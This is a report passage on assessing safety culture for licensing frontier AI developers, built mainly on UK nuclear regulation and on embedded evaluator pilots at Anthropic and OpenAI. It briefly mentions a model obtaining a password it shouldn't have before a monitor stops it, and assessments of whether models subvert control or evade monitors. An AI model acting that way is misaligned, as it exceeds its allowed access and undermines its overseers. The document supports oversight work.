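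To build a nuclear baseline, the company first identifies every role that could affect nuclear safety, including roles whose effects might appear only later. These roles can be at any level of seniority, and they include maintenance workers, people who write safety cases, and people at corporate headquarters who govern safety. The company then states how many people it needs in these roles and how many it has, and explains how it knows the number is enough.

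The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the company to show that the people in post can realistically do the work to the required standard, which a fully staffed organization chart doesn't prove. If a role takes a full working year, one engineer won't be enough, because the company has to allow for leave, illness and training. An absence of more than four weeks calls for a formal risk assessment. One person may hold several roles, but shouldn't both carry out an activity and oversee it. Where there are gaps, the company needs a credible plan for filling them and a way to cope in the meantime, which may mean doing less work.

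The baseline is meant to test the existing organization as well as describe it. ONR tells inspectors to check that a company hasn't just assumed its present structure is adequate. An established company may still cite a good operating and safety record at its current staffing as evidence, although a clean record is a poor guide to the risk of rare accidents.

A licensee's finances are harder to inspect, and ONR's inspection guide *LC 36* explains that routine inspections don't normally examine them. Inspectors instead watch for indirect signs, such as long-standing vacancies, late maintenance or unfunded safety improvements. If an inspector suspects that lack of money is the cause, senior ONR staff take up the matter and may examine accounts and investment plans. They can bring in outside financial experts, although ONR expects to need them rarely.

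A company could have plenty of people and still depend on outsiders to understand its own hazards. ONR therefore expects each licence holder to maintain a core safety capability, the part of the baseline that it must keep in-house so that it always controls and oversees nuclear safety. This includes a design authority, a group of experts with detailed, current knowledge of how the plant works and why its safety case is sound. Some of these experts may be contractors if they are "embedded", meaning that they train and work under the company's own arrangements much as employees do.

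The core also includes the ability to be an "intelligent customer" for work the company buys. Suppose the company pays an engineering firm to calculate whether a pressure vessel will survive another ten years. Its own staff don't have to be able to do every calculation, but they must know that the work is necessary, specify it, set the standard, supervise the firm, and recognize a bad answer. Once they accept the result, the company is responsible for it and can't blame the contractor for an error in its safety case.

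The license holder must be what is usually called the "controlling mind" of its site. Several conditions support this idea. Condition 3, for instance, requires the holder to control property deals so that it "remains in overall control of the site". ONR also applies Condition 36 to the whole licensed company, including offices far from the reactors.

A parent company is a harder problem, because it may set the budget without holding the license. ONR expects the license holder to assess how its parent's decisions could affect safety, and may ask to see the agreement between them. ONR also "anticipates" that whoever controls the budget will cooperate. But the license binds the subsidiary, which remains absolutely responsible for nuclear safety even when another company controls its budget.

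### Removing a team of safety engineers

A license holder might employ twelve engineers to write and check its safety cases, and its directors might want to save money by closing the team and buying the work from a contractor. Under Condition 36, the company would have to put this plan through its own procedure for organizational change, which starts with deciding how serious the change could be. Companies usually sort changes into four categories of seriousness, which ONR illustrates as follows.

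| Category | Effect if the company plans or carries out the change badly | Examples | What ONR expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction in nuclear safety, possibly felt off site | Sale or merger of the license holder; large-scale downsizing or outsourcing of a function significant to nuclear safety | The company waits for ONR's formal agreement |
| 2 | Significant reduction, affecting much or all of a site | Significant cut to a team with an environment, health and safety role; new shift patterns | The company gives at least 20 working days' written notice, and waits for agreement if ONR asks to review the change |
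| 3 | Minor reduction, affecting one plant or department | Small cut to a team | The company enters the change in a register that inspectors sample |
| 4 | Negligible or no effect | Staff leaving when a project ends | The company enters the change in the same register |

The company has to classify the change by what could happen if it went wrong, without counting planned precautions, so the directors can't lower the category by arguing that an excellent contractor makes the risk small. Closing the whole team and outsourcing its work looks like Category 1. If the company thought the case was on the borderline with Category 2, ONR would expect it to choose the higher category, and a qualified person who didn't propose the change should challenge the choice.

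A company could try to avoid attention by cutting two posts every few months and calling each cut minor. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and tells inspectors to look through the register for small changes that belong together. They should also check that the company reviews the cumulative effect of its changes, because a series of unrelated cuts, each harmless on its own and honestly classified, can weaken an organization just as much.

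Next, the company has to justify the plan by comparing it with its baseline, identifying the safety roles that would lose their holders, and showing who would take them over. In this case it would need to keep enough engineers to remain an intelligent customer, so closing the whole team might be impossible to justify. The company should also consider the risk that experienced people will leave during the transition, before the contractor is ready. ONR advises consulting the affected staff, who often know things about their jobs that nobody has written down, and expects the company to consider the effects on culture and morale.

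The implementation plan sets out what has to happen before the engineers leave, such as training the contractor's staff. It also names warning signs to watch, for example overtime or a growing backlog. ONR prefers these to accident rates, which show damage only after it has happened. For a change this large, the company may need hold points, stages it may not pass without permission, and may have to keep the change reversible for a while.

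The nuclear safety committee would normally advise on the plan. ONR would then assess it and, if satisfied, issue a formal document permitting the change. ONR wants to hear about redundancies before any legally required consultation with staff begins. The board should monitor the change until it is complete, then check whether it did what the company intended.

ONR's right to withhold agreement at this point comes from the company's own arrangements, which ONR expects to require its agreement to each serious change. Condition 36 lets ONR approve the company's procedure and halt a change, but doesn't itself require that agreement. ONR calls this right a "derived" power and acknowledges that such powers have "no formal legal basis". Even so, a company that ignored the requirement would have trouble showing that it had implemented its arrangements, which Condition 36 requires it to do.

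If the directors went ahead anyway, ONR could use its formal power to halt the change. It expects to do this rarely and to settle most disagreements by discussion. Rare use may mean that the threat works or that inspectors prefer to avoid confrontation. A halt has limited value once the engineers have taken jobs elsewhere. By then ONR would have to rely on the company's continuing duty to maintain adequate resources, or direct it to shut down the operations it could no longer support safely.

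The procedure works best for planned changes. If the twelve engineers resigned one by one because they disliked their manager, no one would have proposed a change to classify. ONR suggests using the same risk assessment for long-standing vacancies, and for changes of directors and executives, which it accepts are "not necessarily" organizational changes. Replacing the person in a post usually falls under Condition 12 instead. A new chief executive who cares much less about safety than the last one might therefore have a greater effect than the loss of the team, yet get less formal scrutiny.

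### Where culture comes in

None of the 36 conditions contains the word "culture." ONR's *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025) acknowledges that Parliament hasn't prescribed safety culture in law. The guide starts from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. ONR reasons that if a weak culture adds to the risk, an employer may find it "prudent" to assess the culture and reduce the risk.

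ONR then connects culture to four conditions. Condition 12 requires qualified people for duties that may affect safety, so qualified people should assess culture. The regular safety reviews under Condition 15 should cover culture. The management systems under Condition 17 should provide for assessing and improving it, and the resources under Condition 36 should be enough to pay for the assessments and deal with their findings.

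These links are reasonable, but they mostly oblige a company to study its culture and respond to what it learns, and they don't make a bad culture an offense. If an assessment found that engineers were afraid to report faults, ONR could argue that the management system failed to give safety due priority, or that the company's arrangements for reporting incidents didn't work. It would have a much easier case if the fear had led to unreported incidents or to safety posts that nobody would take.

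The Safety Assessment Principles give inspectors a fuller description of what to look for. ONR uses the principles to judge safety cases, and it also applies the four on leadership and management to conditions that require adequate arrangements. In the 2014 edition, which ONR revised in 2020, they are:

- **MS.1, leadership.** Directors and managers should focus the organization on high standards of safety. They should resolve conflicts between safety and production, and make sure that rewards don't encourage unsafe behavior.
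- **MS.2, capable organization.** The company should have the people, skills and knowledge to keep its work safe, including successors for experts who may leave.
- **MS.3, decision making.** Decisions that affect safety should be "informed, rational, objective, transparent and prudent", and people with divergent views should get a hearing.
- **MS.4, learning.** The company should learn from its own experience and from others', and should treat near misses as chances to learn.

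The text supporting MS.3 calls for active challenge in all key decisions that may affect safety, including the board's, and adds that this challenge shouldn't come only from independent assessors or peer reviewers. A company with an excellent independent safety team could still fall short if nobody else questioned these decisions.

Most of the principles use "should" and are guidance to inspectors rather than legal duties. A company can depart from them if it can show that its own approach is equally safe. They matter legally because inspectors use them to judge whether a management system is "adequate". Checking whether a company's leaders really behave this way is a separate problem.

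The IAEA's 2016 requirements address safety culture more directly than the British license does. They state that individuals, from senior managers down, "shall foster a strong safety culture", and that senior managers shall regularly commission assessments of it. Britain implements these requirements partly through ONR's guides, so a rule that is mandatory in the international standard can become an expectation for a British company. ONR must connect that expectation to a license condition before enforcing it.

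### The 2026 revision of the principles

ONR is rewriting the principles. ONR (2025) originally planned to publish the new edition in summer 2026, but it opened a public consultation on July 27 instead (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The consultation closed on September 18, and ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December 2026 as the target for the final version. At the start of December, the consultation draft still appeared to be the latest text.

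The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), gives culture more prominence. Under the 2014 wording of MS.1, leaders should deliver "the characteristics of a high reliability organisation", and culture appears only in the supporting text. The new MS.1 calls for high standards of safety "enabled by effective governance and a positive safety culture". The section on culture that follows makes leaders responsible for fostering trust and open communication through their own behavior and a fair management system.

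The draft also expands the four principles to six. MS.2 now covers the management system, MS.3 records, MS.4 the capable organization, MS.5 the supply chain, and MS.6 continual review and learning. The principle on a capable organization now explicitly mentions financial resources, which brings it closer to Condition 36. The new numbers will cause some confusion until ONR updates its other guides, where "MS.4" still means learning.

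The draft no longer gives decision making its own principle and instead covers it in the text under MS.1. It keeps the call for active challenge and respect for divergent views, but drops the warning that challenge shouldn't come only from independent assessors or peer reviewers. This part of the draft also omits the reminders that past success doesn't guarantee future success and that a lack of major accidents doesn't prove that a company is controlling its risks.

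ONR may have made these cuts more for brevity than because it changed its mind. The document accompanying the consultation (ONR, 2026) describes a significantly shorter text that separates key expectations from detailed guidance, so some of the missing advice may return in the guides. The document doesn't specifically explain the changes to leadership and management.

The draft also would not make safety culture a legal duty. It reserves "must" for a few fundamental principles that closely reflect legal and international obligations. One of those principles requires effective leadership and management for safety, but the sentence in MS.1 that names safety culture uses "should". If ONR publishes the draft unchanged, inspectors will have a clearer text to cite when they criticize a company's culture, but the license conditions they can use to enforce that criticism will stay the same.

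## How a licensing body could judge leadership and culture

An inspector can't observe a company's attitudes directly and has to infer them from what people write, say and do. ONR's *Organisational culture guide for inspectors* lists nine "warning flags" drawn from studies of major accidents: complacency, compromised decisions, poor relations with regulators, drift from standards, isolation from the rest of the industry, badly managed change, missed learning, inconsistent leadership, and staff who take no ownership of safety. Sugden (2024), in *Using Cultural "Warning Flags" within the Office for Nuclear Regulation*, explains that a poor culture usually becomes apparent only after an investigation, so ONR tries to collect the weak signals earlier.

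The method relies on many small observations collected over time. An inspector who visits a site to look at crane maintenance might note afterwards that a manager brushed aside a technician's question. That note means very little on its own, but over several months a number of inspectors record such things, good and bad. The site inspector or a specialist then sorts the notes by flag. The specialist looks for trends and for departments that differ from the rest, and checks the pattern against the site's incidents and earlier assessments. If the result is worrying, ONR can raise it with the company's leaders, send in specialists, or take it into account when deciding how closely to watch the site.

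ONR uses the flags mainly to decide where to look next, and does not regard them as a full assessment of culture. It advises inspectors never to tell a company that its culture is good or poor, but to describe the threats they have noticed and ask questions, such as how the company knows that its culture supports safe work. A licensing body that had to grant or refuse a license on such evidence would rely on it much more heavily than ONR does.

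### Documents and staffing records

Organization charts, budgets, training records, bonus rules and minutes are the easiest evidence to collect. They can show that a company has four testers where its own plan calls for ten, or that managers' pay depends on launch dates. At a British nuclear site, the inspector can compare the figure documented in the nuclear baseline with the payroll. ONR also expects companies to carry out "vulnerability analyses", which identify the posts where a departure would leave a gap and set out what the company would do about it.

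Documents are also the easiest evidence to stage, because the company writes them. It can adopt a policy a month before the inspection, or give someone the title of safety director without any authority. It can write differently for different readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic produced in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The versions are consistent, but someone who read only the public one would have been more certain than the company was.

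The best check on a document is a record that the company made for another purpose and can't easily rewrite. If a policy requires two weeks of testing before a launch, computer logs will show how long the tests ran. Payroll records show who was employed at the time, and the policy's version history shows when someone wrote it.

### Interviews and observation

ONR suggests that inspectors examining a company's staffing talk to four groups: the board and executives, the person responsible for the staffing arrangements, other managers, and the workforce. They may also consult the company's internal regulator, which is its own independent safety function. Much of the value comes from comparing the answers, which can reveal a gap that no group would have volunteered. For example, the directors may believe that anyone can stop a launch, while none of the testers can name a person who has done it.

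ONR has a separate guide for its specialists on qualitative research methods. One of these methods is template analysis, in which the analyst starts with a list of themes, marks the interview passages that bear on them, and revises the list along the way. A colleague can then check the analyst's reading against the transcripts. *Influencing improvements in safety culture using qualitative research methods* (Shaw, 2021) reports that inspectors who applied the guide at one company identified several factors affecting its safety performance. ONR refocused its inspections as a result, and the company used the findings in its improvement plans. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the method, because Shaw is an ONR inspector, and both ONR and the company could have found the findings useful even if they were wrong.

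Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), also combines interviews with observation. RSSB's *An Overview of the ORR Toolkit* lists the five things ORR inspectors consider: leadership, two-way communication, employee involvement, learning, and attitudes toward blame.

A company can skew inspectors' interviews with its staff by choosing who attends, coaching them, or having a lawyer sit in. Even without coaching, a tester who suspects that the answers will get back to a manager may say that everything is fine. Inspectors can reduce the problem by picking names from the payroll themselves, talking in private, and including people who have left. Former employees may have grievances, however, so inspectors need to corroborate negative accounts as well as positive ones.

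An observer at a meeting can see who speaks and whether rank settles the argument. ONR's signs of compromised decision making include groups accepting the view of their loudest member and managers dismissing specialists' concerns because everyone is busy. ONR has also adopted an academic model of five leadership behaviors, which Hazards Forum's *New ONR guidance on safety leadership* summarizes: leaders speak about safety, act safely themselves, keep attention on standards, involve others, and recognize people who work safely. An executive who knows the list can put on most of these behaviors for one afternoon. To check for this, an observer can compare the meeting with the minutes of earlier meetings that no outsider attended, or stay for months, since people have usually stopped performing by then.

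### Anonymous surveys

A survey can reach every employee and show that one team is much more afraid than another. British nuclear companies have had a common questionnaire since July 2023, when Alliance Manchester Business School finished one that ONR had commissioned. According to Shaw (2023), *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, companies can use it to measure their culture and benchmark the results. Surveys are better combined with other methods, as in *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, a six-year study of American nuclear organizations that used surveys, interviews with managers, and focus groups with workers.

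Managers can influence the answers to a staff survey by running it the week after bonuses, or by letting staff know that the company will lose its license if it scores badly. Anonymity also fails in small teams, because everyone in a team of four can guess who complained. An outside body should therefore run the survey and report the response rate for each department. It can then compare the answers with resignations, sick leave and exit interviews.

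Some internal surveys are too small to support much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, criticized one in its review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company judged the risk mainly from a survey of 16 of its own staff. That survey was about a model's abilities, not culture, but a licensing body should be equally wary of a culture survey in which 16 employees vouch for their employer.

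Suppose 60 percent of a company's 1,000 employees answer a survey, and 85 percent of those give favorable answers. That is 510 favorable employees. If the 400 who didn't answer are all unfavorable, the true favorable share is 51 percent, and if they are all favorable, it is 91 percent. The survey alone can't narrow that range, even if everyone who answered was honest. The true share is probably not at either end, but the lower end is a particular worry because people who fear reprisals may also be the people who don't reply. With a 90 percent response rate and the same 85 percent favorable, the range would be 76.5 to 86.5 percent.

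### Incident and near-miss records

In a near miss at an AI company, a model might obtain a password it shouldn't have, and a monitor might stop it before it does any damage. A register of such events shows what went wrong and what the company did about it, but the number of entries is hard to interpret. A company with 200 reports a year may be more dangerous than one with five, or its staff may be more willing to report. If a manager publicly blames someone for a mistake, reports may fall the following month, which would look like an improvement.

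An assessor has to read the company's incident reports directly. It is a good sign if people report small problems and junior staff report their own mistakes. The bad signs listed by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) include blame and scapegoating, investigations that never reach the root cause, and corrective actions that drag on. If four reports of the same fault all list "human error" as the cause, the company isn't learning much.

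A company could pad its register with trivial entries, or leave out a serious event by calling it expected behavior during a test. This is easier to check at an AI developer than at many other firms because its computers record so much automatically. An assessor could take a random sample of 50 alerts from the company's monitoring system and count how many of the serious ones were entered in the register. The assessor would need access to the raw alerts, and the check won't catch events the monitors missed.

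### Records of internal challenge

A licensing body's most direct evidence is the objections staff raised, the launches managers delayed, and the advice managers overruled, because these show what happened when safety conflicted with the company's other interests. An assessor could check how long the company took to answer each objection, whether the objection changed the decision, and whether the person who raised it was promoted in the next round.

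An empty record of disagreements may mean that nobody disagreed, that nobody dared to, or that people settled their disagreements informally before anyone filed a form. Informal settlement is healthy, and the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers it a good sign when challenge is a normal part of routine work, but most routine challenge goes unrecorded. Overruled advice is also ambiguous, because advisers are sometimes wrong and a safety team that is never overruled may be raising only uncontroversial concerns.

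To make its record look better, a company could log objections to projects it had already decided to drop, or claim that a delay with some other cause was for safety. An assessor with inside access could verify a decision like Anthropic's reported six-week delay of a training run, mostly for security and alignment work. The assessor would want to know who asked for the delay, when they asked, and whether the company had the computers ready to start on the original date.

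Different kinds of evidence are much stronger when they all concern one event. An assessor might pick a launch at random from the past year and follow it through the test plan, the logs, the messages between the teams, the meeting minutes, and private interviews with two of the testers. To fake this evidence, the company would have to keep many records consistent for every launch, because it couldn't know which one the assessor would choose.

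### Whether such measures predict safety

Most research on this question uses surveys, and researchers usually call what they measure safety climate. *State of science*, a 2016 review of research on slips and falls, defines safety climate as workers' shared perceptions of safety policies and practices and of the priority that safety gets. Climate is roughly the part of the culture that a questionnaire can capture at one time.

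*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies. Safety climate measured for a whole work group had a correlation of about −0.39 with accidents and injuries, while one worker's own perceptions had a correlation of only about −0.14. A correlation of zero means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is about 15 percent for groups and 2 percent for individuals. A regulator would care about the group figure, which is respectable for social science but leaves most of the difference between groups unexplained.

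Accidents can also affect survey answers. If a worker loses a finger in March and the survey takes place in June, colleagues may rate the company's safety lower because of the accident. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from those that counted injuries before it. An organization's safety climate had a correlation of about −0.24 with later injuries and about −0.29 with earlier ones. So climate has some predictive value, but the effect of accidents on answers is at least as strong. Beus and colleagues also found that questionnaires with poorly chosen content could inflate the relationship, and that climate predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over a longer period. Of the parts of climate, workers' perception of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably,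 which gives some support for paying attention to leaders.

A frontier AI developer that has never had a serious accident will tend to get good answers on a safety culture survey partly because it has never had one. This makes the survey less useful to a licensing body, which wants to know about the risk of future accidents.

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the most relevant study of nuclear power. It compares a survey of 2,876 workers at 63 American nuclear sites, about 97 percent of the total, with the sites' performance at about the same time and in the following year. The performance measures included unplanned reactor shutdowns and workers' allegations to the federal regulator. Sites with better survey results tended to perform better, but the relationships were modest and varied with the part of the survey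 and the performance measure used. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.25 to be distinguishable from chance by the usual standard, and a study that compares many pairs of measures will find a few such correlations by luck. Two of the three authors worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the third for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, so all three had a professional interest in safety culture.

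Later evidence is mostly inconclusive. A 2023 guide from EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, compares surveys from 2017 and 2020 at one contractor with its performance data and reports statistically significant correlations. But with only two surveys at one organization, something else, such as new management or easier work, could have improved both the survey results and performance. The 2016 review calls safety climate a robust predictor of incidents and injuries across industries and countries, but *Relationships among Safety Climate, Safety Behavior, and Safety Outcomes*, a 2018 study of construction workers, notes that some researchers found no relation between climate and how safely people behave.

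One study in the 2016 review looked at managers instead of survey scores, comparing postal delivery offices that had high accident rates with matched offices that had low ones. Managers at the safer offices appeared to communicate better about safety, deal better with hazards that staff reported on their rounds, and investigate accidents more effectively. An inspector could observe these practices, though the comparison can't show whether the better management or the lower accident rates came first.

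The larger gap is that most of these studies count falls, cuts and similar injuries, which are common enough to analyze, rather than catastrophes. A company that prevents such injuries well can still be bad at preventing an explosion. After 15 people died at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were under control. Catastrophes are too rare to test whether culture scores predict them, and for AI developers there is no comparable research even on small accidents. The studies also test questionnaires, so they don't show how accurately an inspector could judge a company after reading the minutes and interviewing thirty people.

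*Illustration 2: how often a flagged company is sound.* Suppose that one company in five has a poor culture. A review catches 80 percent of the poor ones but also wrongly flags 20 percent of the sound ones. Out of 100 companies, the results would be:

| | Poor culture | Sound culture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Cleared | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Half of the flagged companies are sound, so a regulator that refused a license to every flagged company would wrongly reject those, quite apart from the legal limits on refusing a license on such grounds. The review is still useful, since a flag raises the chance of a poor culture from 20 to 50 percent and a clean result lowers it to about 6 percent. The regulator could more sensibly treat a flag as a reason for a second, closer review. If that review were equally accurate and its errors were independent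 of the first review's, 80 percent of the companies flagged twice would have a poor culture, though requiring two flags would miss about seven of the 20 companies that do. In practice the errors would overlap, particularly if both teams interviewed the same coached employees. The results also depend heavily on the assumed share of frontier AI developers with a poor culture, and nobody knows the true share.

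### What AI companies now let outsiders see

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to that of an employee. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, makes a similar case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that a company's procedures, controls and norms often affect the risk as much as the model does, for instance whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how the company responds to worrying behavior. Norms are part of culture, so embedded evaluators could in principle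 assess a company's culture as well as its models.

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Their access resembles that of the company's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them. It had more control over an earlier METR review, published on October 20 under older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review entirely, though it redacted nothing.

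On November 5, METR published its first report with the deeper access, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, with around fifteen staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

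Inside access also let METR disagree with the company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Such a finding bears on management as well as on models, because it may show that the company is slow to notice its own warnings.

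OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the arrangement as a pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of the terms and concludes that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. The two companies' arrangements compare as follows.

| Assessor | Subject | Access | Publication |
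|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, starting with the speed of AI research | Six people, similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can redact predefined categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Redactions of confidential information; limits on using staff conversations |
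| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Interpretability researchers working with OpenAI's staff | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors | Records and saved versions of the model from that run | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information |
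| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are any good | Six weeks from early December, selected models and tests | Redactions; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

None of these assessments is about safety culture. Amodei's original description comes closest, because someone who verifies that a company keeps its safety commitments will eventually have to ask why it broke one. The METR staff at Anthropic are also well placed to notice how people behave, but such incidental observations are more like ONR's warning flags than an assessment.

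The rules on talking to employees would be a serious obstacle to studying culture at OpenAI. Apollo Research can't publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is tolerable for a claim about a model, because Apollo can test the model. But if six engineers say privately that they are afraid to delay a launch, Apollo may have no independent way to establish it, and could then publish it only if OpenAI attested to its own failing. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest, and explain how this limits its conclusions.

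OpenAI also partly decides whom the assessors talk to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on a pre-approved list. An employee with a complaint about management is unlikely to welcome that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

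Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends. In return, Transluce can publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. A licensing body could learn something from the refusals alone. ONR counts it as a warning flag when a company uses security as an excuse for not sharing what it knows. AI developers have real secrets to protect from competitors and thieves, so the assessor would have to judge whether a refusal protected a secret or hid something embarrassing. Knowing whether testers fear their managers would not help a competitor build a better model, so a report on culture ought to need fewer redactions than a report on research speed.

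The assessors' independence is another difficulty. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and it has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of those companies. Gyges's accusations of bad faith go well beyond this evidence, but the complaint about authority is sound. Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. A license could make access compulsory, but it could not supply more evaluators or remove their social ties to the people they assess.

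Even independent evaluators with full access would need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Methods for assessing culture are slightly further along, since nuclear regulators have at least written down what they look for and researchers have tested some of the questionnaires. But no published assessment has applied those methods to a frontier AI developer. Anthropic has set December 15 as its target for proposing how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

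## Licensing a new or fast-growing developer with no safety record

Most evidence about a company's safety culture comes from what the company has already done. An inspector can look up how long managers took to answer an objection, or follow one of last year's launches through the logs. A new company has no objections on file and no launches. Its safety policy may be excellent, but nobody there has yet had to choose between the policy and a deadline. A company that has grown very fast is in a similar position, because the people who made its record may now be a minority of its staff.

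Britain's nuclear and bank regulators admit an applicant with no record partly on the strength of its plans, then grant further permissions as the company builds the organization it described. Requiring a record from the start would exclude every new company. Granting permissions in stages avoids this without relying on the applicant's promises alone.

### How ONR licenses a new company

ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (April 2026) describes the current process for applicants. A company can enter the process if it has a credible plan to install a reactor or other licensable plant, a suitable site, and an agreement to pay ONR's costs. Government officials check the company's finances. When it formally applies, it doesn't need all the people and skills of a license holder, but it does need enough competent staff to deal with the regulators and credible plans for getting the rest before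 ONR grants the license.

By then, however, the company must have fully developed its arrangements for complying with the eight license conditions, out of 36, that ONR calls the "building block" conditions. They are Conditions 1 (the meaning of terms), 6 (documents and records), 10 (training), 12 (qualified staff), 13 (the nuclear safety committee), 14 (safety documentation), 17 (management systems) and 36 (organizational capability). Most of these concern the organization rather than the plant. Arrangements for commissioning a reactor can wait until the company is closer to having one. So the company must have working arrangements for training people and taking advice before it has to make many dangerous decisions.

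The application also includes a safety management prospectus, which describes the policy, structure, governance, management systems and staffing the company will use to manage safety. The company submits its nuclear baseline and details of its arrangements for independent challenge with the prospectus. ONR's *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites* (2022), a procedure for its own staff, treats the prospectus as part of the safety case. The company therefore has to support it with evidence, but much of the evidence from a new company is about what it intends to do.

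ONR gets better evidence mainly through shadow working, a trial period in which the applicant follows its own arrangements as if it already held the license. If the arrangements require the safety committee to consider a certain kind of design change, the committee meets and considers one. ONR watches how the arrangements perform. It sets no standard length for the trial, but wants it to last long enough for the company to find faults, correct them and test the corrected arrangements.

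The applicant reviews its own readiness before it applies. ONR's inspectors then assess the dossier, consult the environmental regulator, and write a project assessment report that recommends a decision to the chief nuclear inspector. For this report, the company must formally confirm that it is satisfied it is ready to hold the license. If the inspectors find serious shortfalls, they explain them and give the company a chance to fix them. If the company does not fix them, the chief inspector can refuse the license and must give reasons. The company has no statutory right of appeal, but it can apply again.

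The license alone doesn't allow a company to start a reactor. ONR may grant it before the company has finished the safety report that justifies construction, and sees advantages in doing so early because the license conditions then govern the rest of the company's development. ONR keeps control through hold points, typically before the company pours the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety, brings in fuel for commissioning, and starts the first chain reaction. According to ONR's procedure, inspectors can also use hold points and Condition 36 to regulate organizational capability that is incomplete at licensing. For example, they could let a company build with a small team but not bring in fuel until it had trained enough operators.

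Each stage gives the company a short record that ONR can use in judging the next one. The weakness is that refusal gets more expensive over time. By the last hold point the company may have spent billions, and an inspector whose only objection is that managers don't listen to their engineers will be under heavy pressure to let the company go ahead.

### What a rehearsal can show

ONR usually expects the most shadow working from a company that has never held a license, or from a license holder taking over another company's site. This trial substitutes for what ONR learns from routine inspections about how well a license holder's arrangements work. A license holder that is only extending its site may need little or no shadow working, because ONR already has that knowledge.

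A frontier AI developer could rehearse a launch with a model well below the frontier. Suppose the company with four testers did this, running the full set of tests, holding the launch meeting and asking the director to sign. An observer would soon see that the tests took three weeks instead of one and could watch what the director did about it, neither of which the written procedure would show.

A regulator would learn less from the rehearsal about whether managers punish delay. Managers would know that the license depended on their behavior, and no customers would be waiting for the model, so most could be patient. Shadow working is therefore better evidence of capability than of culture. ONR describes its purpose in roughly those terms, as testing whether management arrangements are adequate and robust. ONR's guides offer no evidence on whether companies that do well in shadow working later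 have fewer incidents.

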